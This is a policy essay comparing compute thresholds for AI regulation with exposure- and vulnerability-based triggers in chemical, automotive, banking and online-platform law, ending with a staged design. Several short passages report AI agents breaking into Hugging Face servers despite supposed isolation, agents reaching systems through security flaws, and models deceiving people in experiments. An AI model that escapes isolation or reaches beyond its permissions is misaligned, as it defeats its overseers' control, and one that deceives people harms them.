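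Hooker also complained that the laws did not properly define how to count training compute. Many commercial systems combine several separately trained models. If a developer combines two models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the system passes the EU threshold only if the regulator adds the two figures, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler thought such details were minor because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. They advised counting only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and the most they knew of for a language model was about 14 percent.

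Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to get around holds for a developer who starts from nothing with a fixed method, but few developers now work that way. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months and might soon exceed pre-training compute. A count that left it out would then miss most of the training. Adding the two together is also misleading, because an operation used for reasoning training has added more capability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total could differ widely. *Beyond Training* lists other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing smaller model, building on parts of other models, or enlarging a trained model instead of starting again.

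The two sides come closest to agreeing on specialised models. President Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker noted that one model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that much compute without any obvious increase in danger, and that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of its training data. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the threshold made sense. Biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so the threshold would cover a great many laboratories, and the quality of the data matters more to what these tools can do.

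Hooker's last objection is that compute leaves out some things that affect risk. If two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to be safe, both models get the same figure. The figure also stays the same when someone connects the model to tools or to other models. Heim and Koessler don't dispute this. They would leave bias in hiring or public services mainly to rules on how organisations use AI, and copyright to rules that cover every general-purpose model.

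### Measuring risk and choosing whom to examine

Much of the disagreement arises because Hooker and Heim and Koessler mostly address different questions. Hooker asks whether compute measures risk. She concludes that it does so badly, and the evidence about exposure and vulnerability supports her. Heim and Koessler ask whether compute is a reasonable way to choose which developers must investigate their models. It could be reasonable for that purpose even if it measures risk badly.

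Later work has largely adopted that position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that compute has limited power to predict risk because it ignores how models are distributed and adopted, but suggests that thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a simple first screen. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats compute as an initial metric. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* would base deployment decisions on tests of the model and use compute only to decide which models to test first. The agreement is a little less independent than it looks. Heim, for instance, also co-wrote a study for the European Commission's research service (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). It proposes regular reviews of the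 EU threshold and would have developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run.

Which developers to examine depends only partly on the size of the risk. An examination is most useful where people know least, and they know least about models larger than any before. It is also more useful before release than after. And the developer has to be able to pay for it, which a company that has just spent $70 million on chips usually can. A regulator who cared about all three considerations would have reason to use compute even in the bottom row of the table, where it explains only 8 percent of the variation in risk.

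A filter's two kinds of mistake have very different consequences, however. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which ten deserve close examination, and a compute threshold selects 20 models, including eight of those ten. Developers then test the other twelve selected models and find little, which costs money but does no lasting damage. The two models that the threshold missed are never tested, and later stages cannot correct this because they apply only to models selected at the first. The usual defence, that compute is only a first filter, therefore applies only to the models selected unnecessarily.

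A compute filter tends to miss three kinds of model: cheap models with many users, small specialised models, and models fine-tuned or distilled from larger ones. Heim and Koessler rely on other laws to catch these, which can be enough only if those laws exist. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere policy primer based on Hooker's essay, asks governments to consider alternative or additional ways of choosing which models to examine. Defenders of compute could mostly accept that request.

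### Whether hazard alone should be enough

Someone could also accept that compute tracks only hazard but deny that this is a defect. On this view, if a model could contribute to a catastrophe, its present exposure doesn't matter, because exposure can change overnight. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model for all ChatGPT users at its release. A thief can copy a model's weights, and nobody can recall them once they are on the internet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a project with only a handful of users, and Heim and Koessler note that user numbers may not track the risk from misaligned models or from theft before release. They add that actual harm is the most direct measure, but that irreversible harm comes too late to act on.

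A small calculation shows the force of this. Suppose 100 people have access to a model, and there is a 5 percent chance that within a year someone will steal the weights and publish them, after which a million people will use them. The expected number of users at the end of the year is:

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 ≈ 50,100

People with access today make up about 0.2 percent of that number, so a trigger based on current users would miss nearly all of the exposure that matters.

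Under this argument, the exposure term becomes the logarithm of the largest exposure a model could soon have, instead of its current exposure. If that maximum is about the same for every model, because any model's weights could spread worldwide, the exposure term hardly varies. Vulnerability also hardly varies between models that could assist the same attack, because the attack would be on the same society. Only hazard still varies much, so a compute figure that correlates 0.9 with it explains about 81 percent of the variation in risk instead of 27 percent.

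For the worst harms, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, this is a strong reason to require an examination and good security before release, rather than waiting to see how many people use the model. But it supports a compute threshold only as far as compute tracks hazard. For pandemic risk, a specialised biological tool may deserve more attention than a large chatbot trained with a hundred times the compute. Compute is also almost useless for predicting a model's propensities, which matter most for catastrophes caused by a model acting on its own.

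The assumption that every model could soon reach everyone is also too strong. A company that guards its weights well and vets its customers lowers the 5 percent in the example, perhaps by a lot. If its duties stay the same either way, the law gives it no reason to take these precautions. Lawmakers could keep the duty to investigate for every model above a certain level of hazard and relax some of the other duties for developers who can show that they control access. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to ask for good evidence, since OpenAI believed its agents were isolated.

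Most harms are also gradual and reversible. The software that wrongly rejects tenants does harm one application at a time, and the total depends on how many housing associations buy it. They take months to decide, so a regulator could track the number of buyers and act when it became large. The model inside that software might be trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP and show no dangerous skills in tests. A rule based only on hazard would then not cover it, however many applicants the software rejected.

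## Existing rules that count exposure and vulnerability

Regulators in several other industries consider more than the hazard when deciding who needs oversight. In the United States, a chemical plant's duties depend partly on how close its neighbours are. Carmakers rate whether a driver could cope with a fault, bank supervisors estimate how much damage a bank's failure would do to others, and the EU counts the users of online platforms. The AI Act and some American state laws also contain tests unrelated to compute, but these have a much shorter track record.

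### Chemical plants and their neighbours

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. The federal regulation (eCFR, *§ 68.10 Applicability*) covers a site when a process there holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. The EPA's original list had 77 toxic substances, with thresholds from 500 to 20,000 pounds. J. J. Keller's *List of substances* (2024) gives 5,000 pounds for acrolein and 20,000 for acrylonitrile. The EPA set lower thresholds for chemicals that are more poisonous or spread more easily through the air. A single compute threshold makes no such adjustment, because it counts every operation equally, whatever the model is learning.

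The owner of a listed site then has to work out whom an accident could reach. EPA's *Applicability of Program Levels*, a guide for owners, tells them to assume a worst case, usually the release of everything in the largest vessel, and calculate how far the cloud would travel before it became too thin to cause serious injuries. The owner draws a circle of that radius on a map and looks inside it for "public receptors", places where the public regularly spends time. Homes, schools, offices and parks count, but ordinary roads don't.

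The result helps assign each process to one of three levels. eCFR's *§ 68.12 General requirements* lists the duties. The owner reports on all of a site's processes in one plan.

| Level | Which processes | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | No public receptor in the circle, no accident with serious offsite effects in five years, and response plans coordinated with local emergency services | Analyse the worst case, report past accidents and certify that the process qualifies |
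| Program 2 | All processes that fit neither of the other levels | Assess hazards fully, set up a management system, and run simplified prevention and emergency programmes |
| Program 3 | Processes that fail the Program 1 test and belong to certain industries or come under the federal workplace standard for chemical processes | The same, with a fuller prevention programme that covers contractors and changes to equipment |

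Suppose a plant stores 100,000 pounds of ammonia, ten times the threshold, as a chilled liquid in a tank with a containment wall around it. In the worst case, the cloud would be dangerous up to 0.3 miles away. The nearest house is 0.32 miles away, and the plant has had no accidents. If it has also coordinated with the local fire service, the process qualifies for Program 1. Then someone builds a house 0.28 miles from the tank. Although the tank and its contents have not changed, the process no longer qualifies for Program 1. It moves to Program 3, because the workplace standard covers ammonia in that quantity, and the owner has to update the plan.

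The distances of 0.3 and 0.32 miles come from the EPA's guide, which warns that models of gas clouds are "not precise predictions". It advises owners to accept the higher level if they can't show on a map that the house is outside the circle. Government maps are accurate enough to show a gap of 100 feet, so this owner could claim Program 1. But even with an accurate map, the cloud could travel further than the model predicts.

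Owners can reduce their duties by making the plant safer. A containment wall limits how fast spilled ammonia evaporates, which shrinks the circle. Chlorine and other toxic gases kept under pressure usually have a circle several miles wide, so few such processes qualify for Program 1. An owner whose only covered process falls below the threshold quantity must leave the programme within six months, according to the EPA.

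The test counts exposure crudely. One holiday home in the circle has the same effect as a hospital and three schools. It also ignores differences in vulnerability, because the owner uses the same dangerous concentration for a healthy adult and a child with asthma. The circle only shows who is exposed, although the EPA calls the area inside it the "vulnerable zone".

A list of regulated substances can also omit a dangerous one. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The company had submitted a plan for its ammonia, but the EPA's list did not include ammonium nitrate. An executive order after the disaster led the EPA to tighten the programme's requirements in 2017. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), most of the new requirements never took effect. The agency rescinded or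 changed some of them in 2019, restored many in 2024, and in February 2026 proposed to cut them back again.

In the text of its proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA estimates that the cuts would save about $240 million a year. It justifies them partly by a lack of specific data showing that the requirements reduce accidents. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). These disputes mostly concern what companies must do once they are in the programme, and the basic test of quantity and distance has been in place since 1996.

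A newer American rule on water pollution also combines quantity with location. Sites must check whether a spill could do substantial harm if they hold at least 1,000 times the amount of a substance whose release they would have to report, and are within half a mile of navigable water or a channel leading to it. There is no record of how well this works, because the EPA has postponed compliance from 2027 to 2030 (National Law Review, *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements*, 2026).

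The EU deals with quantity and location separately. Its Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town contaminated by dioxin in 1976, puts sites into two tiers according to the quantity of dangerous chemicals they hold. The lower tier starts at 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia, and the upper tier starts at 25 and 200 tonnes. Operators divide the quantity of each chemical by its threshold and add the results, and a total of 1 or more puts the site in that tier. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia comes to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it is in the lower tier, although neither chemical would put it there alone. Lower-tier operators must notify the authorities and write an accident-prevention policy. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan.

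A site's tier does not depend on its neighbours, but the directive requires national authorities to keep suitable distances between dangerous sites and homes, public buildings and major roads when they approve new development. In the ammonia example, building the house in the United States increases the plant's duties, while a European planning authority could refuse permission to build it.

Planning rules work less well where homes already exist. Toulouse had grown around the AZF fertiliser factory by 2001, when an explosion there killed about 30 people in and around the site. In 2003, France passed a law that lets authorities buy or expropriate homes close to dangerous plants, which is a far more expensive way to reduce exposure than refusing permission to build them. The directive's thresholds can also leave out dangerous sites. The lower-tier threshold for fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate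 is 1,250 tonnes, and the depot in Texas had only a few dozen.

### Faults in cars

Carmakers use the voluntary standard ISO 26262 to decide how carefully to design electronic systems. For each way a function could fail, their engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (exposure), and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm (controllability).

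| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | Not used | More than 10% of driving time | Not used |

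The engineers look up the three ratings in a table to find the required automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D, the strictest. Adding the ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Here are two functions with plausible ratings:

| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
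|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The power steering turns the wheels by itself at motorway speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Both headlights go out on an unlit road at night | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |

Either failure could kill someone. The headlights get a lower level because the car spends less time on unlit roads at night and most drivers could brake safely. The standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation for the steering, and less than one in 10 million hours for the headlights. The steering's level, ASIL D, also requires more thorough testing and more independent review.

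Adding ratings is safer here than multiplying scores in a risk matrix, because most steps on the exposure and controllability scales represent roughly a tenfold change. Adding these ratings is like adding logarithms, so the sum roughly tracks the product of the underlying quantities. Severity has no such numerical scale, so the total still depends partly on judgement.

Controllability is a form of coping capacity, and few other rules measure it before an accident. But "exposure" has a narrower meaning in ISO 26262 than in disaster management. Under the standard, engineers must ignore how many vehicles have the function, so a steering system gets the same level whether it is in 500 cars or 5 million. That makes sense for an engineer who wants each car to be safe, but a regulator concerned with total harm would also need the number of cars.

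The manufacturer chooses the ratings, and a difference of one step changes the required level, so companies can reach different levels for similar functions. SAE International, an engineering association, has published guidance to make the ratings more consistent. It is hard to say how many accidents ISO 26262 has prevented, because cars have become safer in many ways at once. The standard also covers only malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, applies when a system works as designed but still makes a mistake, such as a camera system taking a lorry for the sky, and many failures of AI models are of this kind.

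### Banks whose failure would spread

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, created a score to identify global systemically important banks. Each year, large banks report figures on their activities, called indicators. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. The final score is the average of the scores for five equally weighted categories, shown here for an invented bank.

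| Category | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, investments and other commitments | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed to and by other financial firms | 250 |
| Substitutability | Payments and other services that customers would struggle to replace | 900, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries | 150 |
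| Average | | 280 |

A bank that scores 130 or more counts as systemically important and must hold extra loss-absorbing capital equal to at least 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The invented bank scores 280, so it must hold 1.5 percent. Without the cap on substitutability, it would score 360 and have to hold 2 percent. The cap stops one category from dominating the score, but here it also lowers the requirement for a bank whose customers have few alternatives.

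The score measures the damage a bank's failure would do to the rest of the financial system. It covers exposure and the vulnerability of other firms but not the probability of failure, which other banking rules address, so it is almost the opposite of a compute threshold. Adding the five categories is reasonable because they all concern the consequences of the same event, and a bank with no foreign business can still do enormous damage at home.

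Much of the score depends on figures from the end of the year, and banks have learned to adjust them. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that systemically important banks reduced several activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. Banks with more to gain made larger reductions. Researchers at the US Federal Reserve found that American banks lowered their scores mainly by cutting derivatives in the fourth quarter.

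A bank just above a boundary can lower its capital requirement by slightly reducing its score. A bank with a score of 335 needs an extra 2 percent of capital. If it shrinks its figures in every category by 2 percent on 31 December, its score falls to about 328 and it needs only an extra 1.5 percent, although it may be just as important to other banks in February. In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures.

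### Counting users of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bases its main threshold on how many people use a service. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have extra duties. Providers publish their own user figures every six months.

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to these extra rules. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users over the six months to March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions.

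OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce risks to elections, children, and users' physical and mental well-being, among other things. It must also pay for a yearly outside audit and give vetted researchers access to data. The Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November, shows no further action on ChatGPT since the designation.

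The law lagged behind the growth of OpenAI's search service. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly search users in the EU for the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million for the six months to September 2025. The new duties start about 15 months after that second period ended, and the number of users grew by another third in the meantime.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some ChatGPT users use the search function, and many conversations never involve a web search. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think there is a case for including the chat function. This matters for people in distress, because most of them probably aren't searching the web when they confide in a chatbot.

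Counting users is harder than it sounds. In 2023, Technius, the company behind the adult video site Stripchat, reported about 31 million monthly users. It had started with about 62 million visitors and subtracted the 49 percent who, by its calculation, left after viewing one page:

62 million × (1 − 0.49) ≈ 32 million

The Commission objected that the starting figure already left out most of these brief visits. It used 62 million and designated the site. Technius later recalculated the figure as 37 million. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in October 2026, as Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains. The court noted that the DSA doesn't prescribe a method for counting users, and ruled that a later correction could not undo a decision based on the figures available at the time. Two of the three estimates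 for the same site and period were below the threshold, and one was well above it.

Stripchat was no longer under the extra rules by the time of the ruling, because the Commission had ended its designation in May 2025. The DSA, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires the Commission to end a designation when a service stays below 45 million users for a full year. The six-month averages and the one-year wait make it harder for a service to escape the rules through a brief dip, as banks can at year-end.

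Whether a service exceeds the threshold can depend on which users are counted. The Commission's list gives two figures for the fashion retailer Zalando, 74.5 million users for its retail business and 26.8 million for content from third parties. Only the first is above the threshold.

The Commission has put 28 services under the extra rules. It has fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. The threshold itself measures only exposure. Providers consider hazard and vulnerability afterwards, when they have to assess the risks. A service that badly harms a small number of people never reaches that stage, and neither would software that 40 housing associations use to sort applicants.

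### Reach in the AI Act

Besides setting a compute threshold, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to "high-impact capabilities". The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Factor it measures |
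|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Hazard, indirectly |
| Quality or size of the training data | Hazard, indirectly |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use | Hazard, indirectly |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Hazard |
| Test results, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, and access to tools | Hazard, and exposure through the tools |
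| Impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Exposure |
| Number of registered end-users | Exposure |

None of the criteria measures vulnerability. Two directly measure exposure, but only one of these sets a numerical threshold, at 10,000 business users. Reaching that threshold has a weaker effect than passing 10^25 FLOP. It creates a presumption that the model has a high impact on the market, which the Commission weighs with the other criteria. The provider must notify the Commission when a model passes the compute threshold, but not when it reaches the user threshold.

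The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 registered business users would be about 0.03 percent of them. Most commercially successful models would probably meet this criterion, which makes it less useful for distinguishing between them. It can also understate a model's reach. If a software company registers as a business user and sells a product built on the model to 40 housing associations, the model's developer may count only one user. People can also run a model with public weights without registering.

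The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation on grounds other than compute, so the exposure criteria appear to be unused. How far the Commission could rely on them is uncertain, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer of a weak but very popular model could argue that this definition excludes the model. The Commission could answer that Article 51 refers to an equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities.

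### Uses on the high-risk list

A separate part of the AI Act regulates systems according to what people use them for, regardless of how much compute was used to train the underlying model. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure, essential services, policing and the courts. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices can also be high-risk, under separate product rules.

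The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, make human oversight possible and have the system assessed before selling it. Organisations that use the system also have duties. These rules had not yet taken effect in late 2026, so there is no evidence of how well they work.

The list defines exposure by the type of use, not the number of people affected. A system that filters job applications is on it whether the employer receives 50 applications a year or 500,000. This avoids having to count users, and it protects the applicants. But a small difference in wording can decide whether a use is covered. Software that sorts applicants for flats would probably be high-risk if a housing association used it on behalf of a public authority to decide who gets housing assistance. If a private landlord used the same software on the same number of applicants, it could fall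 outside the list unless it also assessed their creditworthiness.

A system with a listed use is exempt from the duties if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents by type. The provider must record its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

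Vulnerability matters more in deciding what goes on the list. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses within the eight areas, and requires it to consider whether the people affected can opt out, whether they are in a weak position because of age, knowledge or economic circumstances, and whether the outcome is easy to reverse. It must also consider how widely the system is used and whether it has already caused harm. The Commission makes this assessment once for a whole category of use. This makes it simpler for a company to find out whether the law applies, because it doesn't have to measure its customers' vulnerability, but a well-run hospital and a struggling one get the same classification.

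Some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies and banks that assess creditworthiness, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, describing which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. As with the DSA, the more detailed assessment of vulnerability comes after the rules already apply.

### What revenue indicates

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that meet both its compute threshold and a revenue threshold of $500 million for the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same revenue figure.

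Revenue is only loosely related to exposure. A company could reach $500 million through about 2.1 million subscribers paying $240 a year each, a handful of large government contracts, or a parent company's sales of something unrelated to AI. A free model with 100 million users might bring in almost nothing. Revenue also doesn't indicate what a model has permission to do, and because the test uses last year's figure, it can miss a company whose product has just become popular.

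The revenue test makes more sense as a measure of who can afford to comply. A company with $500 million in revenue can pay for a safety team and a detailed risk framework. A university laboratory that trained an equally capable model might not be able to, although its model could be just as dangerous. Because the test applies in addition to the compute threshold, it can exempt developers from duties but cannot extend those duties to a widely used model trained with less compute.

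Since January 2026, an Illinois employment law has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. It covers employers with as few as one employee in the state, regardless of the developer's revenue or the model's training compute.

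## What a fuller trigger would require

A trigger is the measured condition that brings a legal duty into force, such as 10^25 FLOP of training compute or 45 million users. The rules for chemical plants, banks and online platforms show that a trigger can account for exposure, and sometimes for vulnerability. To do the same for AI, lawmakers need measures that companies can apply in practice and that are still related to harm. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, uses the term "governance misspecification problem" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails.

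### Six tests for a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends asking when a quantity becomes known, how easily people can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. A trigger should also be affordable and legally certain, and it should depend on something the regulated company can change. This makes six tests if we treat verification as part of being hard to game.

The duties a trigger can support depend on when a developer learns that the law applies. If it learns this only after releasing a model, it is too late to protect the model's weights during training. Measurement is good enough if two competent people get roughly the same answer for the same system, at a cost that companies and the regulator can both bear.

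A trigger is hard to game if a company can't escape it without also reducing the risk. Outside checks also make gaming harder. The California report cites a New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders couldn't tell whether those companies were breaking the rule or exempt from it.

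Legal certainty means a company can work out its legal position from the text of the law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models in August 2026 without specifying its criteria, which would leave developers unable to prepare for them.

Finally, a company should be able to improve its position under the trigger by making its system safer, as the owner of a chemical plant can by building a containment wall. A developer can get below a compute threshold only by using less compute, which usually makes the model weaker but no better protected.

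| Measure | Known in time | Measurable | Hard to game | Affordable | Legally certain | Company can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, with clear counting rules | Yes, but mostly by weakening the model |
| Capability tests | Before release | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, often at the cost of useful skills |
| Propensity tests | Before release, but fine-tuning can change the result | Poorly | No | Partly | No | Yes, through training |
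| Reach | After first use | Yes for users, poorly for others | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if the law sets a method | Yes, unless the weights are public |
| Permissions | Before each deployment | Yes, for permissions granted | Partly | Yes, for one organisation | Partly | Yes, within a day |
| Sector vulnerability | Partly, because it changes | Partly | Partly | Not for one company | No | Rarely, if the company is a developer |

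The ratings are judgements, and better standards could improve several of them. No measure passes every test.

How easily developers can game a compute threshold depends on what the law counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if the count covered only the final training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the final run, 3 × 10^24 for branches it abandoned, and 2 × 10^24 for a teacher model whose outputs it used as training data. The final run alone is below the EU threshold, but the total of 1.3 × 10^25 is above it. The full count is harder to game but a slightly worse guide to capability, because an abandoned branch may have added nothing to the finished model.

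Capability tests track danger more closely than training compute does. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law imposes duties whenever a developer finds a dangerous skill, developers have a reason not to look for one. The tests also go out of date. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that models soon reach the top of each benchmark and new benchmarks replace the old ones. It argues that companies would lack legal certainty if they had to rely entirely on capability tests, and asks for the tests to be an optional alternative to compute.

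Propensity is even harder to test, because researchers disagree about whether a model that deceives people in an experiment would do so in ordinary use.

Before switching on an agent, an organisation can list what the agent has permission to read, change and spend, and it can withdraw a permission the same day. But the list leaves out anything, such as the servers at Hugging Face, that the agent could reach through a security flaw.

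### Comparing the proposals

The California report sorts thresholds into four kinds, each with a precedent in another area of law.

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent | The report's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer employees need not keep certain injury logs | Generally undesirable, since small firms can build influential models |
| Cost | Training compute | A factory needs a permit if it could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on its type | Not to be used alone |
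| Model | Score on finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Promising, if people can trust the tests |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's threshold of 45 million users for online platforms | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

The report advises lawmakers to start from their purpose. They can exempt small firms if they want to spare start-ups, test for a particular skill if they want to prevent its misuse, and measure impact if they want to prevent large-scale disruption. They should also be able to change both the metric and its threshold.

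California's legislators followed only part of this advice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations, but the bill still used compute to select developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could then extend to everything such a company does at the frontier, including how it protects its algorithms and how its staff use unreleased models. Regulators would no longer have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company would regularly report any major new capability or dangerous propensity in any of its systems.

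A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing a $1.2 billion budget between two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. They acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less.

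For now, the Institute for Law & AI prefers compute, combined with other metrics, to developer-level thresholds. The California report also warns against developer-level thresholds, but mainly because general measures such as headcount would miss small AI companies and cover large firms that only experiment with AI. Measuring spending on AI research would avoid much of that problem, but it is still a poor guide to exposure because a company can serve millions of people with a cheap model.

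*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safety measures. Ideally, the final decision would depend on a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. British nuclear regulators, for example, regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

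Risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to decide such questions alone, so Koessler and colleagues would mainly use them to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most $50 million a year to the damage from one kind of cyberattack. Criminals make 500 attempts a year, with or without AI, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Every percentage point that AI adds to the success rate then adds $10 million:

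500 × 0.01 × $2 million = $10 million

Extra safeguards should therefore begin at the capability level that raises the success rate by five points. If better backups halve the damage per success, the limit rises to ten points. A capability threshold set this way accounts for vulnerability, although the developer only has to test its model.

The inputs are hard to get. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about malicious actors and society's weaknesses. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them can steer the total. Governments would still have to choose an acceptable level of risk, and existing practice offers little guidance because the accepted likelihood of an accident that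 kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and countries.

The most detailed work on exposure is *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Anyone who offers access to a model, including companies that host other developers' models, would report each month how many users sent it more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the reported numbers for each model.

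They expect companies to start reporting at some thousands of users, which would include hundreds of companies, and expect reach to affect a model's legal status only when it has millions of users. Since nobody knows how many users most models have, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold. They reject download counts because downloads don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because people often don't know which model they are using.

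This method would correct an undercount in the AI Act's test of 10,000 business users by also counting people who use apps that other companies build on a model. But Röttger and colleagues leave out people who only receive a model's output, because otherwise almost every internet user would count. They also set aside models used in critical settings such as healthcare. The method would still miss the 3,000 people whose applications for flats are sorted by a model.

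In their view, reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but it is almost certainly doing harm already, mainly by spreading biased or misleading answers. This is reasonable for bias but less convincing for dependence, because a model that failed at every hospital in a region at once could kill people even if it had no dangerous skills.

Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining scores from many benchmarks into a few measures of general capability. A model's legal status would then depend less on any one test, but the measures would not cover exposure or vulnerability.

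### A staged design

A law could use these measures as each becomes available. The following design combines the proposals, and nobody has tried it.

| Stage | What the regulator looks at | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, including teacher models | Above a threshold, the developer notifies the regulator, secures the weights and agrees a testing plan |
| Before use outside the development team | Capabilities and propensities | The developer and outside testers test the model, and the results determine its safeguards |
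| From first internal use, with monthly updates | Reach and permissions | High reach, or permission to act in a critical function, brings in a model that compute missed |
| Every year, and after a major change | Vulnerability of each sector, assessed by a public body | The regulator tightens or relaxes duties for use in that sector |

A model comes under the rules if it has any one of high compute, high reach or critical permissions. A model that exceeds only the threshold for users or permissions must still undergo the tests it skipped.

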